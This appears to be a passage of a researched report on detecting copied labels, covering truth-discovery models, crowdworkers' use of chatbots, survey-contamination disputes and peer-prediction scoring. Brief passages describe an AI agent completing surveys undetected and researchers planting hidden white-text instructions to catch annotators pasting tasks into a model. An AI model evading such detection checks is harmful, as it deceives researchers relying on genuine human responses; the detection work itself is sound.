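Applying the formula requires knowing which shared values are false, but the purpose of detecting copying is to find those false values. Dong and colleagues therefore use a program that repeats its estimates. It estimates which sources are dependent, discounts the votes of likely copiers and chooses the winning values, then uses those values to estimate the dependence again. It repeats these steps until the choices stop changing.

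In the example, the three votes for BEA as Carey's employer shrink to about 1.24. That is still more than the one vote each for UCI and AT&T, so this version gets Carey wrong and the other four researchers right. A second version also estimates each source's accuracy and gives more weight to accurate sources. By its eleventh round, it estimates the accuracy of source 1 at 0.97 and source 3 at 0.40, close to the true figures of 1 and 0.4, and it gets Carey right as well.

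The program must allow for copying from the first round. Otherwise, the values from a source with many copiers may win the first vote, and its mistakes then count as shared true values. The same problem arises in annotation if most annotators copy the model and the organiser takes the majority label as correct. The model's mistake is then treated as the right answer, and the evidence of copying disappears. Diagnostic items avoid this if the organiser establishes the correct labels independently.

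### When one wrong answer is popular

In the formula, Dong and colleagues assume that all false values are equally likely, as Dickenson did for exam options. They acknowledge that this is often untrue, since out-of-date values and values that resemble the truth turn up more often than others.

Both weights in the formula can be written as 1 − *c* + *c*/*p*, where *p* is the probability that a source working alone gives the shared value. For a true value *p* is 1 − ε, and for one of *n* equally likely false values it is ε/*n*. On a diagnostic item, *p* is the comparison rate.

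Suppose that sources still err 20% of the time, but 80% of their mistakes fall on one of the three false values and 10% on each of the other two. The popular mistake has a *p* of 0.16 and a weight of 5.2, while each rare one has a *p* of 0.02 and a weight of 40.2. The original formula gives all three a weight of 12.2. If two sources shared the popular mistake on five such facts, the formula would exaggerate the odds of copying about 70-fold, and two independent sources could easily look as if one had copied the other.

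The 2009 paper offers two ways to relax the assumption. One replaces 1/*n* with the probability that two independent mistakes coincide, which is 0.66 in this example instead of 0.33. The weight falls to 6.3, but it is the same for every shared mistake, so it remains too high for the popular one and far too low for the rare ones. The other method uses the program's estimate of how likely each value is to be true. The program will rate a false value that many sources give as fairly likely, so sharing it counts for less. If the estimate is 50%, the weight is only about 2.

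That second method can miss real copying, because a mistake may be popular in the data because many sources copied it. An organiser who judged the popularity of "faulty product" from the suspected annotators' labels could miss copying in the same way. This is another reason to measure *p* on people who worked without the model.

### Bookshops and planted falsehoods

Dong and colleagues tested their models on data from AbeBooks.com, a site where many bookshops list their stock. The task was to identify each book's authors from 877 shops' listings of 1,263 computer-science books. They checked the results against the covers of 100 randomly chosen books. Majority voting got 71 of them right. A model that allowed for differences in the shops' accuracy but not for copying got 79, and one that allowed for copying but not for differences in accuracy got 83. Allowing for both raised the number to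 87, and also treating similar author lists as partial support for each other raised it to 89.

Widely copied shops weren't reliable sources. Ten shops each appeared to have more than ten copiers, yet a majority vote among those ten was right about only 58% of the books.

These results show that discounting likely copiers helps to find the right authors, but not that the suspected shops copied, because nobody had a list of who copied from whom. With the settings used, an error rate of 0.2, a copying rate of 0.8 and 100 possible false values, a shared mistake also multiplies the odds of copying by about 400. But the most common error in the majority vote's author lists, with 23 cases, was a missing author, and two shops could easily leave out the same co-author without copying.

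Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, compared many methods of resolving conflicts in data from 55 stock-market sites and 38 flight sites. They found that sites shared data, often of low quality, but that inaccurate information about copying could make the final results worse.

Dong and colleagues also simulated a group of conspiring sources competing with 25 others, five of which were independent. One conspirator supplied data and the rest copied from it. All of them gave the same false value for one chosen fact, and the researchers measured how many conspirators it took to make the program accept it. When the copiers copied everything, even 1,000 conspirators failed. When the first conspirator had an error rate of 50% on the other facts and the rest copied 80% of its values for them, the group needed about 500 members. When the copiers copied half of those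 values, six members were enough, because they looked like independent sources.

Four conspirators were enough when the first was right about all the other facts and the rest copied 80% of its values. Dong and colleagues explain that the program gives more weight to accurate sources. The same kind of group needed more than 700 members to get five false values accepted. An accurate AI model resembles the first conspirator, which is another reason to plant several diagnostic items.

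### Partial copying, direction and chains

The basic formula allows for partial copying through *c*, but it assumes that the copier decides separately about each value. In practice, a shop that copies a book's title will probably copy its authors too. Dong, Berti-Equille and colleagues (2010) show how much this matters in *Global Detection of Complex Copying Relationships Between Sources*, using two invented pairs of sources. The sources in each pair list the same five records, each with four values besides its identifying key, and agree on 12 of the 20 values. The agreements are scattered in one pair, while the other pair has three identical records and two that differ in all four values.

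A calculation that treats the values separately gives both pairs odds of about 14 to 1 against copying. When the calculation allows for the copying of whole records, the evidence favours copying by 188 to 1 for the pair with three identical records and by 1.4 to 1 for the other. An annotator who uses a model for the last hour of a shift would leave a similar cluster of matches, which a count over the whole shift could fail to reveal.

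Agreement alone doesn't show which source copied from the other. One clue is that a copier may be more accurate on the entries it shares with the other source than on the rest. Suppose one bookshop has correct data for 90% of its books, while another has correct data for 90% of the books both shops list but only half of its others. The second shop is the likelier copier, since its good data seem to come from elsewhere. This clue often fails. When the follow-up study simulated chains in which each source copied from the one before, the 2009 method found every case of direct copying but got the direction right in only 18% of them.

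The newer method therefore also uses each source's formatting and the set of facts it covers. If a site writes one author as "Loshin, Peter" and another as "Jonathan Lazar", and two other sites each use one of those styles throughout, the mixed site probably copied from both.

Indirect copying can also create false suspicions of direct copying. A site that copies from a copier repeats the original's mistakes, and two sites that copy from a third share its mistakes even if neither copies from the other. The 2010 method first accepts the copying relationships that explain most of the other agreements, then checks whether the remaining pairs still agree more than those relationships would explain. On data from 18 weather sites, comparing pairs in isolation produced 38 suspected cases of copying, of which 12 were on a reference list of 14. The full method produced 14 suspected cases, of which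 11 were on the list. The list is uncertain because only five of its entries rested on evidence from the websites about their partners or sources, and the researchers inferred the other nine. On the AbeBooks data, the method cut the number of suspected pairs from 1,553 to 465.

All this assumes that every source is in the data. If the original is missing, two sites that copied from it may appear to have copied from each other.

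### Annotators in place of websites

*Incentivizing the Workers for Truth Discovery in Crowdsourcing with Copiers* (Jiang, Niu and colleagues, 2019) uses the same formula and table of employers, but with crowdworkers in place of websites. Its method looks for workers who copy from one another. Two workers who both used an AI model would look like such a pair, because the model's answers are not in the data. Adding those answers, as if the model were another worker, removes this confusion.

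It also makes the calculation simpler than for websites, because the organiser already knows the suspected source and the direction of any copying. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) mentions a similar case on Twitter, where researchers can use the record of who follows whom instead of inferring every connection from the data.

Shared opinions can still be mistaken for copying. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, warn that two reviewers may give the *Star Wars* films similar ratings because science-fiction fans generally like them. Labels for toxicity or for the better of two chatbot answers have the same problem. A wrong answer that is common among AI models is also hard to trace to one model, because an annotator could have taken it from any of them.

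The formula needs one more change, because a model's answer can vary from one query to the next. A value copied exactly from a website is certain to match, so a different value rules out copying on that fact. But an annotator may ask the model about the charger message, receive the correct answer "return" and submit it. The label then differs from the recorded mistake even though it came from the model. With a reproduction rate *r*, the two weights on a diagnostic item become

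match: 1 − *c* + *cr*/*p*

no match: 1 − *c* + *c*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)

As before, *c* is 0.8 and *p* is one fifteenth, or about 0.067. If the model always repeats its mistake (*r* = 1), a match favors copying by 12.2 to 1, and a different label counts against it by 5 to 1. If *r* is 0.9, the ratios are 11 to 1 and 3.5 to 1. If *r* is 0.5, they fall to 6.2 to 1 and 1.6 to 1, so the item is much weaker evidence about the annotator either way.

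## Language models enter annotation work, 2023 to 2026

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a crowdworker who wanted to copy needed another person's answers. ChatGPT gave everyone with an internet connection the same source to copy from. The first attempts to count how many workers used it focused on writing tasks.

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) reran an old task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Around 1 June 2023, 44 workers condensed abstracts of medical papers into summaries of about 100 words, for a dollar each. The researchers picked this task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a language model, so heavy use of models was likely.

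The researchers detected model use in two ways. The first was a text classifier, which estimates how likely it is that a model wrote a text. They trained it on summaries that people had written for the original study, before ChatGPT existed, and on 320 that ChatGPT produced from the same instructions. It correctly classified 99% of the summaries it had not seen. It marked 21 of the 46 new summaries as synthetic at a probability threshold of 50%, and 15 at a threshold of 98%. The much-quoted estimate that 33% to 46% of workers used a model comes from those two counts. Because there were so few summaries, the margins of error extend from 20% to 61%.

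The second method was to record keystrokes and pasting. Workers had pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries, which proves little by itself because many had copied passages from the abstract. But of the 13 summaries that shared almost no text with the abstract, the classifier marked 10 as synthetic even at the stricter threshold. It marked none of the five summaries that workers had typed in full, which suggests that false positives were uncommon, though five is a very small sample.

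A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), gave the same kind of task to 161 workers on Prolific, a platform that mainly serves researchers, and again estimated that about a third had used a model. It then tested ways to prevent this with 720 workers in nine conditions. Asking workers directly not to use a model, and showing the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy its text, cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking them to summarise "in your own words" made no significant difference. Prevention also had drawbacks. Workers who received the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's key terms, and disabling pasting removes the paste record that organisers could use to detect model use.

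The follow-up paper predicted that workers would start using models for multiple-choice questions too, if they weren't already, but its data could not show whether they were.

### Free text and multiple-choice answers

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed Americans about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, using both kinds of question. The survey page recorded what participants copied and pasted. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in outside text of similar length, anyone who pasted at least once for every open-ended question, and anyone who admitted to using AI. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk.

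After an explanatory paragraph, participants answered a multiple-choice comprehension question. Only 67.4% of the flagged participants got it right, compared with 90.9% of the others. Yet ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly when Xu and Malkin tried them. The researchers guess that some people use a model for the questions that require writing and click through the rest themselves without paying much attention.

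The comparison is weaker than it looks because the flagged participants and the others came mostly from different platforms. The published percentages imply that 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk, but only 8 of the 153 others did. Mechanical Turk had a reputation for careless answers long before chatbots, and about 41% of its participants connected from closely related internet addresses, which may mean some of them were working together. Regardless of platform, if all 46 had submitted the answer of a model that gets the question right, nearly all would have been correct, but about 15 were wrong.

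Flagged participants also differed from the others on six of nine multiple-choice questions about their experiences and opinions. For example, they were more comfortable with a drone capturing their image in a private space such as a bedroom. Xu and Malkin could not tell whether a model had supplied these answers or people had clicked at random. Comparing the answers with models' answers to the same questions could have helped to distinguish the two, since random clicks would not favour a model's choice.

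AI-written text is therefore a poor guide for label buyers trying to tell whether labels are copies. Suppose the shop's annotators must choose a category for each message and explain their choice in a sentence. One annotator reads the charger message, chooses "return", and has a chatbot write the explanation. Another asks the chatbot for the category, submits "faulty product", and writes the explanation themselves. A text classifier may flag the first annotator, whose label is independent, and pass the second, whose label is a copy. An organiser who removed everyone with AI-written explanations could increase the share of copied labels.

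### The dispute over how common it is

Estimates of AI use among Prolific workers range from 0% to 35%, and those for Mechanical Turk go as high as 83.7%. Researchers disagree sharply about what these figures mean. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers through crowdsourcing, 44 said they had noticed workers using language models, which gives little indication of what share of answers a model wrote. Researchers with more than five years' crowdsourcing experience reported it more often (60%), perhaps because they had run more studies or knew what to look for.

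The more prominent debate is about surveys. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that an AI system could complete a survey without being caught. Writing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), he described language models as a "potential existential threat" to online survey research. He and Samuel Frederick later argued in a letter that contamination was already "real and substantial".

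Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that this work conflates three things: people who get help from a chatbot, software agents that fill in a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that operate undetected on a survey platform with no person involved. Showing that an agent can pass one survey's checks does not show that it could build a credible account history on a platform that looks for accounts run by agents. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code. Westwood and Frederick, they add, did not publish their questionnaire, sampling procedure or analysis, and apparently had not applied the usual quality filters before reporting a rate. PNAS rejected the letter. One of its five authors, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, and David Rothschild used to advise the company, which has an obvious interest in the answer. However, both men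 also co-wrote the follow-up study that found a third of Prolific workers using models to write summaries.

Gordon also led a Prolific-funded study, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies as probably not human, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. In a trial, Prolific's detection tool had correctly sorted 125 surveys completed by AI systems and 124 completed by people. Gordon thinks even the flagged responses came mostly from crude, old-fashioned bots, because their quality was low, while the chatbots his team tested did better than people on nearly every measure. Westwood replied that nobody outside Prolific can verify the claims, since the company has not released the tool to other researchers. Each side accuses the other of publishing results that outsiders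 cannot check. Gordon's figures cover automated respondents and don't measure how many people ask a chatbot for help.

The best evidence on how often online study participants use AI to answer comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. In their study, 408 Prolific workers, all weekly users of ChatGPT, shared their ChatGPT histories and records of completed studies. The researchers looked for conversations that took place while a worker was doing a study. Of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, 1.00% contained ChatGPT output that could have answered some part of the study. The rate showed no detectable rise over that period.

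About 68% of the workers had consulted ChatGPT on at least one submission, but 21 people, or 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Excluding them lowers the overall share of assisted submissions to 0.40%, which implies that even these heaviest users consulted ChatGPT on only about 5% or 6% of their submissions on average.

These findings are compatible with the earlier estimate of a third, because summarising a medical abstract is the sort of chore that people hand to a chatbot, while most studies on Prolific are not. They also make Westwood and Frederick's figures look high for Prolific research in general. Sehgal and colleagues note that the rate they observed is less than a quarter of the 4.4% that one of that letter's projections is based on.

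The true rate may be higher than the study found, because about three-quarters of the workers also used another AI service, such as Gemini or Claude, whose records the researchers did not have. But the researchers recruited only regular ChatGPT users, which probably pushed the rate up. A language model sorted the conversations, and its results differed from a human reader's on 12 of 100 submissions. Workers who knew they had broken rules may have declined to share their records, although those who shared them used ChatGPT about as much as those who did not.

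If annotators copied 1% of their labels from a model, the damage to a gold standard would be slight. The model, if its true error rate were 2%, would appear to err 1.98% of the time. If they copied as often as Xu and Malkin's Mechanical Turk participants appear to have used AI, the same model would appear to err less than 0.4% of the time. An organiser can't know which copying rate to assume without knowing where the annotators come from and how they treat this task.

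### Why text detectors cannot examine a label

Text classifiers rely on habits of wording, so they need enough text to detect them. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested six classifiers on answers to three real surveys. They measured the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI answer a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen human one, where 0.5 is chance. When a model had written the whole answer, the best detector for each survey scored between 0.81 and 0.93. When a model had only polished a person's answer, the best scores fell to between 0.64 and 0.74. When an agent imitated a particular respondent throughout the survey, most scores were close to chance.

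Wang and colleagues improved on this result by looking at patterns across each respondent's answers, such as how much the answers vary in length. The method needs several free-text fields per person, and it became less accurate when the researchers removed half of the fields.

A label is the extreme case of this problem. The words "faulty product" are the same whether a person chose them after reading the message or copied them from a chatbot, so a detector that sees only the label must give both the same score. To do better, it would need to know which message the label belongs to and what label the model gives that message. A detector with that information is testing whether the person's answers match the model's.

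Velutharambath and colleagues' survey shows how much researchers depend on wording to detect AI use. Among the 44 researchers who had noticed it, 28 cited an AI-like writing style, 19 cited answers that were too fluent or generic, and 14 cited similarity between workers. Of these signs, only similarity can also appear in labels, where it usually has an innocent cause, such as two accurate annotators agreeing on nearly everything.

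### Paste records, timing and self-report

Behavioural records look more promising, because a worker has to act to consult a chatbot. But both of Xu and Malkin's paste rules require the participant to paste something into the survey, so they would miss everyone who took only a label from a chatbot and clicked it. A record of the worker copying the item's text might still indicate chatbot use, but people also copy text to translate it or look up a word, and someone who takes a screenshot leaves no such record.

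Rilla and colleagues observed up to 45% of participants copying or pasting text in their own studies. Xu and Malkin describe this as an upper limit on AI use, because copying doesn't confirm that anyone used a model. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants wrote stories in full-screen mode and could not paste text from outside. The researchers acknowledge that a determined participant could still have used AI on another device and typed the result with plausible pauses. They excluded, but still paid, one person who wrote almost without stopping, and they admit that this person might simply have been a confident writer. An annotator could also use AI on a phone, and would not need to imitate natural typing to enter a label.

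Switching to another browser tab is also a weak sign. Xu and Malkin tried flagging everyone who left the survey page at least as many times as there were open-ended questions. This agreed with their main rules for 79.9% of participants, but flagging nobody would have agreed for about 77%.

Completion speed is not a consistent sign of model use either. The researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues cited unusually fast completion as a warning sign as often as writing style. In the follow-up study of summaries, workers who admitted using a model finished about 22% faster. But Xu and Malkin's flagged participants were slower, with a median of about ten minutes against six, although the difference was not statistically significant. Researchers have less reason to expect model use to save time on labels, since choosing a category for a short message may be quicker than asking a chatbot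 about it. Schroeder and colleagues found that showing annotators a model's suggestions moved their labels towards the model's but did not make them work faster. The suggestions also made annotators more confident, so asking them how sure they were would not have exposed the influence either.

The remaining option is to ask workers whether they used AI. In the follow-up study, only 11 of the 31 workers whose behaviour strongly suggested AI use admitted it. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific participants admitted it, including the five whom the paste rules flagged. On Mechanical Turk, 38.8% said they had used AI, but some of them may have been clicking at random.

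Survey estimates of past use also differ. In one survey that Stanford GSB describes, about a third of Prolific users said they had at least sometimes used a model to answer open-ended survey questions. Sehgal and colleagues asked 504 Prolific workers whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11% said yes. They also used a method that hides individual answers. Participants reported only how many statements on a list were true for them, and some participants' lists included a statement about using AI. The difference between the groups' average counts put the share who had used AI at 14%, which was not significantly different from the 11% who said so directly.

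Both figures look low beside the 68% found in the chat histories. Around 63% of the surveyed workers said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68% of those had used it on a study, the share of all workers would be at least 43%. But the people who handed over their histories had made about 1,700 submissions each, so they had many chances to use it once, and someone who did so two years ago may have forgotten. In annotation, people also can't report influences they are unaware of, such as the habits that Vicente and Matute's participants kept after they no longer had an AI adviser.

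### What is known about labelling itself

Sehgal and colleagues come closest to measuring it. Of the 7,100 assisted submissions, 52.6% involved what they call bounded responses, meaning choices, ratings or exact answers such as a number. That is about 3,700 submissions, or half a percent of all submissions, so people do use chatbots even for answers that take a single click. Researchers approved 99.7% of these submissions for payment. Prolific's own tool for detecting chatbot help could not have detected it in these responses, because the tool checks only open-ended questions.

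This is not a copying rate for labels. The study doesn't report how many of the 712,930 submissions called for bounded answers, and it groups annotation with opinion and personal questions. The researchers could see ChatGPT's answers but not what the workers then submitted. A submission counts as assisted if the worker asked ChatGPT about any part of it, and 40% of the assisted submissions contained a single exchange. The copying rate *c* is a share of items, so in a study with many questions it could be far below the share of submissions that were assisted.

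Experiments on labelling have mostly measured what happens when the organiser shows annotators a model's suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues found that seeing a model's answer strongly influences the labels annotators choose. These experiments don't measure how often annotators seek out a model's answer on their own.

There is even less evidence about experts. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) hired an annotation service to compare pairs of AI-written plans for machine-learning research and say which was better. In a pilot, the researchers caught one annotator using a language model. They then added warnings and hidden instructions in white text, which a model would read if an annotator pasted in the task. They also told the service to enforce strict rules against AI use. The case shows that annotators may use a model even for difficult, specialised judgments, but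 one case is not enough to estimate how common copying is.

No one appears to have published a rate of undisclosed model use for work that consists only of labelling, whether by crowdworkers or by experts. Prolific's figures may not carry over, because its workers move between short, varied studies and would have to decide to consult a chatbot each time. An annotator who sorts thousands of similar messages under one contract can write a single instruction for the model and reuse it all day.

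## Scoring annotators after allowing for a model's answers

If wording, timing and paste records can't reveal a copied label, the evidence has to come from the labels themselves. The published method closest to a test with planted items is from Zhang and colleagues. It scores each annotator on how well their labels agree with other people's, after allowing for the answers a language model would give, and it needs neither planted items nor correct answers. The method builds on *peer prediction*, a way of rewarding honest work when nobody can check the answers.

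### Rewarding agreement

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005, which rewards people according to how well their answers predict other people's. Two annotators who read the same comment carefully will often choose the same label, so agreement between them is some evidence that they did the work.

The simplest version, which *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls output agreement, scores an annotator by how often their answers match someone else's. It is easy to exploit. If only 5% of comments are toxic, annotators who label everything "not toxic" without reading will agree with each other every time.

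*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) describes a remedy that Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh published in 2013 for yes-or-no questions. Annotators gain a point if they and a peer give the same comment the same label, and lose a point if their label for one comment matches the peer's label for a different comment. Someone who always answers "not toxic" gains and loses points equally often, so their average score is zero.

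Shnayder and colleagues extended this to questions with more than two answers and called the result *correlated agreement*. Their method treats two labels as agreeing if they occur on the same item more often than their overall frequencies would predict, so one person's "joyful" can agree with another's "happy" for the same face. For yes-or-no questions, this usually means that the labels are the same. If annotators can learn about an item only by working on it, they can't score higher than they would by working honestly, and they score lower if they answer without looking.

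### When everyone has the same source

That last condition fails when annotators can ask a chatbot. In an invented example, a model labels 400 of 1,000 comments "toxic" and 600 "not toxic". The table shows how two honest annotators label the same comments.

| Model's label | Comments | Both say "toxic" | Both say "not toxic" | They differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 400 | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Not toxic | 600 | 60 | 480 | 60 |

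The two annotators agree on 86% of the comments. Each labels 33% of them toxic, so one annotator's label for a comment matches the other's label for a different comment about 56% of the time (0.33² + 0.67²). Each annotator's score is the difference, 0.30.

Two annotators who both submit the model's labels agree on every comment. Their labels for different comments agree 0.4² + 0.6², or 52%, of the time, so their score is 1 − 0.52, or 0.48. This is higher than the score for annotators who do the work, which the rule was meant to reward.

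In this example, copying scores better than working only when at least about a quarter of the annotators copy. A single copier among honest annotators agrees with them on 75% of comments and scores only 0.22.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, assumed that people can all base their answers on something irrelevant but easy to observe, such as an essay's length. They proved that any scheme that computes rewards only from people's reports, without prior knowledge of how honest reports are distributed, will in some settings reward this shortcut more than honest work.

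Evidence on whether people exploit this is mixed. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment in which workers on Mechanical Turk played many rounds of a simple game with peer-prediction rewards. They soon coordinated on untruthful answers that paid more, and were less truthful than people who had no incentive either way. In other experiments that Gao and colleagues cite, people answered honestly. Annotators who use a language model don't have to learn to coordinate, because they can get the same answers from it without ever being in contact.

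### The conditioned score

Zhang and colleagues solve this by comparing annotators only within groups of comments that the model labels the same way. An earlier paper, *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018), also tried to separate information that takes effort to obtain from information that takes little, by asking well-informed people to predict what less informed people would say. When the low-effort information comes from a language model, the organiser can get it directly from the model.

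The procedure has four steps.

1. The organiser collects the model's labels and groups the comments by label.
2. For each comment that an annotator labelled, the organiser randomly picks another annotator who labelled it. The annotator gains a point if the two agree.
3. The organiser randomly picks a different comment that this peer labelled, from the same group. The annotator loses a point if their label for the original comment agrees with the peer's label for this one.
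4. The organiser averages the points within each group, then combines the groups in proportion to their size.

With *M* for the model's label, as before, the expected score is

the sum over labels *k* of P(*M* = *k*) × [P(agree on the same comment | *M* = *k*) − P(agree across different comments | *M* = *k*)]

Among comments the model labelled "toxic", the two honest annotators agree on 80%. Each labels 60% of these comments "toxic", so one annotator's label for a comment matches the other's label for a different comment 52% of the time. The difference is 0.28. Among comments the model labelled "not toxic", they agree on 90% of the same comments and 74.5% of the time on different ones, a difference of 0.155. Weighting these differences by 0.4 and 0.6 gives each annotator a score of about 0.21.

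A copier labels every comment in the "toxic" group "toxic". An honest peer labels about 60% of them "toxic", so the copier agrees with the peer about 60% of the time, whether the organiser compares their labels on the same comment or on different ones. The difference between the two agreement rates is zero, as it is in the other group.

| Pair | Ordinary score | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest annotators | 0.30 | 0.21 |
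| A copier and an honest annotator | 0.22 | 0 |
| Two copiers | 0.48 | 0 |

### What the method assumes

The copiers in this example received exactly the answers that the organiser recorded. But a model can answer differently when asked again. Suppose a copier's model returns "not toxic" for 10% of the comments in the "toxic" group. If these comments are random, the copier still scores zero. They are more likely to be borderline comments that people also have doubts about. If honest annotators label 70% of those comments "not toxic", compared with 40% of the whole group, the copier's score in this group rises to 0.06. Two copiers whose models change their answers on mostly the same comments can score 0.12 together.

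Zhang and colleagues first prove a strong guarantee that requires such leftover connections to be almost absent. The copier's model answer must add almost no information about the correct label once the organiser's own model label is known. Two copiers' answers must also be almost unrelated, given both the organiser's model label and the correct one. Under these assumptions, no way of combining the model's answer with one's own judgment can beat honest work by more than a small margin.

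They also prove a more limited guarantee from a weaker assumption. Within the groups, the labels of two honest annotators must be more closely related than those of two copiers or those of a copier and an honest annotator. The example satisfies this, because 0.28 is greater than both 0.12 and 0.06. The weaker assumption is enough if annotators use the naive strategies described earlier, where on each item they work honestly, copy outright or guess outright.

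The guarantee for naive strategies doesn't cover annotators who form their own judgment and then blend it with the model's. In the paper's example, two annotators each answer "no" only if both their own judgment and the model's answer are "no". If the joint probabilities of their two model answers differ by 0.1 from what independence would imply, honest work scores 0.28 and blending scores 0.32. Someone who sees a model's suggestion while working could easily blend in this way.

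The score also counts any agreement that the organiser's model doesn't explain as a sign of good work. Two annotators gain a point if they misread a comment in the same way or if they both copied from a different model.

### Tests on simulated cheaters

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two labelled datasets. One contained 3,459 social media comments on political news, which workers on Mechanical Turk had judged for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity. Five workers labelled each comment, and each worker labelled 73 comments on average. The other contained 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers. Two ordinary labellers and two experts, all from Prolific, rated each pair on a five-point scale from "A clearly better" to "B clearly better".

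GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small versions of Gemma, Mistral and Phi each labelled the same items three times. The researchers could therefore treat one answer as the organiser's record and the other two as the answers that two copiers received.

The strong assumptions generally failed. Even after the researchers allowed for one answer from a model, two further answers from the same model usually remained related. They measured this on a scale twice as large as that of the scores above. Random answers give about 0.05 on this scale, and GPT-4's figure for the chatbot comparisons was 0.26. The failure is less clear for hatefulness, where three of the five models had figures below 0.05.

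The weaker assumption generally held when the organiser's record came from the same model that the copier used. The researchers compared pairs of models with pairs of people in 100 combinations of models and labelling tasks, and the people's labels were more closely related in 99. The exception was GPT-4 on the chatbot comparisons, where the figure was 0.26 for two of its answers and 0.23 for two people's. When the copier's model differed from the organiser's, the copier's labels often remained much more closely related to people's than random answers would be.

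To test how well the scores detect cheaters, the researchers replaced some real annotators with simulated cheaters. Some submitted a model's label for every item, some picked labels at random in proportion to how common each label was, and some gave the most common label 90% of the time. Each type made up between 0% and 20% of the crowd. The researchers then calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which Wang and colleagues used for text detectors. Here, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen real annotator scores better than a randomly chosen cheater.

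The most striking result came from the chatbot comparisons in which the copiers used GPT-4, where the conditioned score had an average AUC of 0.85 and the best of the four alternatives had 0.70. This advantage disappeared when the copiers used any of the other models. The table compares the conditioned score with ordinary correlated agreement and with the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates the correct labels and each annotator's error rates together.

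| Model that the copiers used | Conditioned score | Ordinary correlated agreement | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Gemma | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Mistral | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Phi | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

One likely reason is that GPT-4's preferences were closer to people's than the other models' were. Before the researchers allowed for the model's answers, GPT-4's labels were more closely related to human labels than two experts' labels were to each other. Annotators who copied the other models may have stood out as poor annotators, which the Dawid–Skene method can detect without any information about the model.

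GPT-4 on the chatbot comparisons is also the combination for which the weaker assumption failed. The two findings are compatible because the assumption guards against cases where most of an annotator's peers are copying too, and in the simulations at most a fifth of the annotators copied from a model.

On the social media comments, the conditioned score had or tied for the highest average AUC in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and type of label. Its advantage over the best alternative was only 0.01 or 0.02 with GPT-4, but for offensiveness it reached 0.12 with Gemma and Phi. The organiser may not need the model's answer to every item. When copiers made up 15% of the crowd, the model's answers to half the items were enough for the conditioned score to beat ordinary correlated agreement in every case except hatefulness with GPT-3.5.

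An AUC of 0.85 means that the method ranks a random cheater as more suspicious than a random honest annotator about 85% of the time, not that it identifies 85% of copiers. The figure also covers cheaters who never used a model. Zhang and colleagues counted all the original annotators as honest when calculating it, though they acknowledge that some may have been cheating too. The simulated copiers used a model for everything, whereas real annotators may use one only occasionally.

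All five models are also old, and newer ones may be harder to tell from people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models, human coders and 165 American crowdworkers on texts from published studies. The models' agreement with the coders closely followed the coders' agreement with each other, and the crowdworkers agreed with the coders less. This suggests that a crowdworker who copies a model could look more like an expert than one who works alone. It doesn't directly test the weaker assumption, which concerns what people have in common beyond the model's answer.

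The task probably also matters. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), replacing a person with a language model did not meaningfully change how much a group agreed on film ratings. The same test did not show this for fact-checking data from PolitiFact.

No later study appears to have tried the conditioned score on newer models or on annotators known to have copied. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) instead adapts peer prediction to rankings, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses it to evaluate and train language models.

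### Checking against known answers

An organiser who has some trusted labels can manage without using peer prediction. Gao and colleagues considered a scheme that compares a random sample of each person's answers with a trusted evaluator's, and pays a fixed amount for the rest. They proved that this scheme can motivate honest work with fewer trusted answers than many schemes that combine such checks with peer prediction.

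A random check is unlikely to catch an annotator who copies an accurate model. If the model is right 98% of the time, the copier passes 98% of the checks. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) analyses how this affects pay. When an annotator can submit an AI's suggestion, checking it improves the label only if the suggestion is wrong. If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the extra reward for careful work falls tenfold, so an organiser who pays per correct label has to pay ten times as much to get the same effort. Even under more complicated pay rules based on accuracy, the pay needed grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

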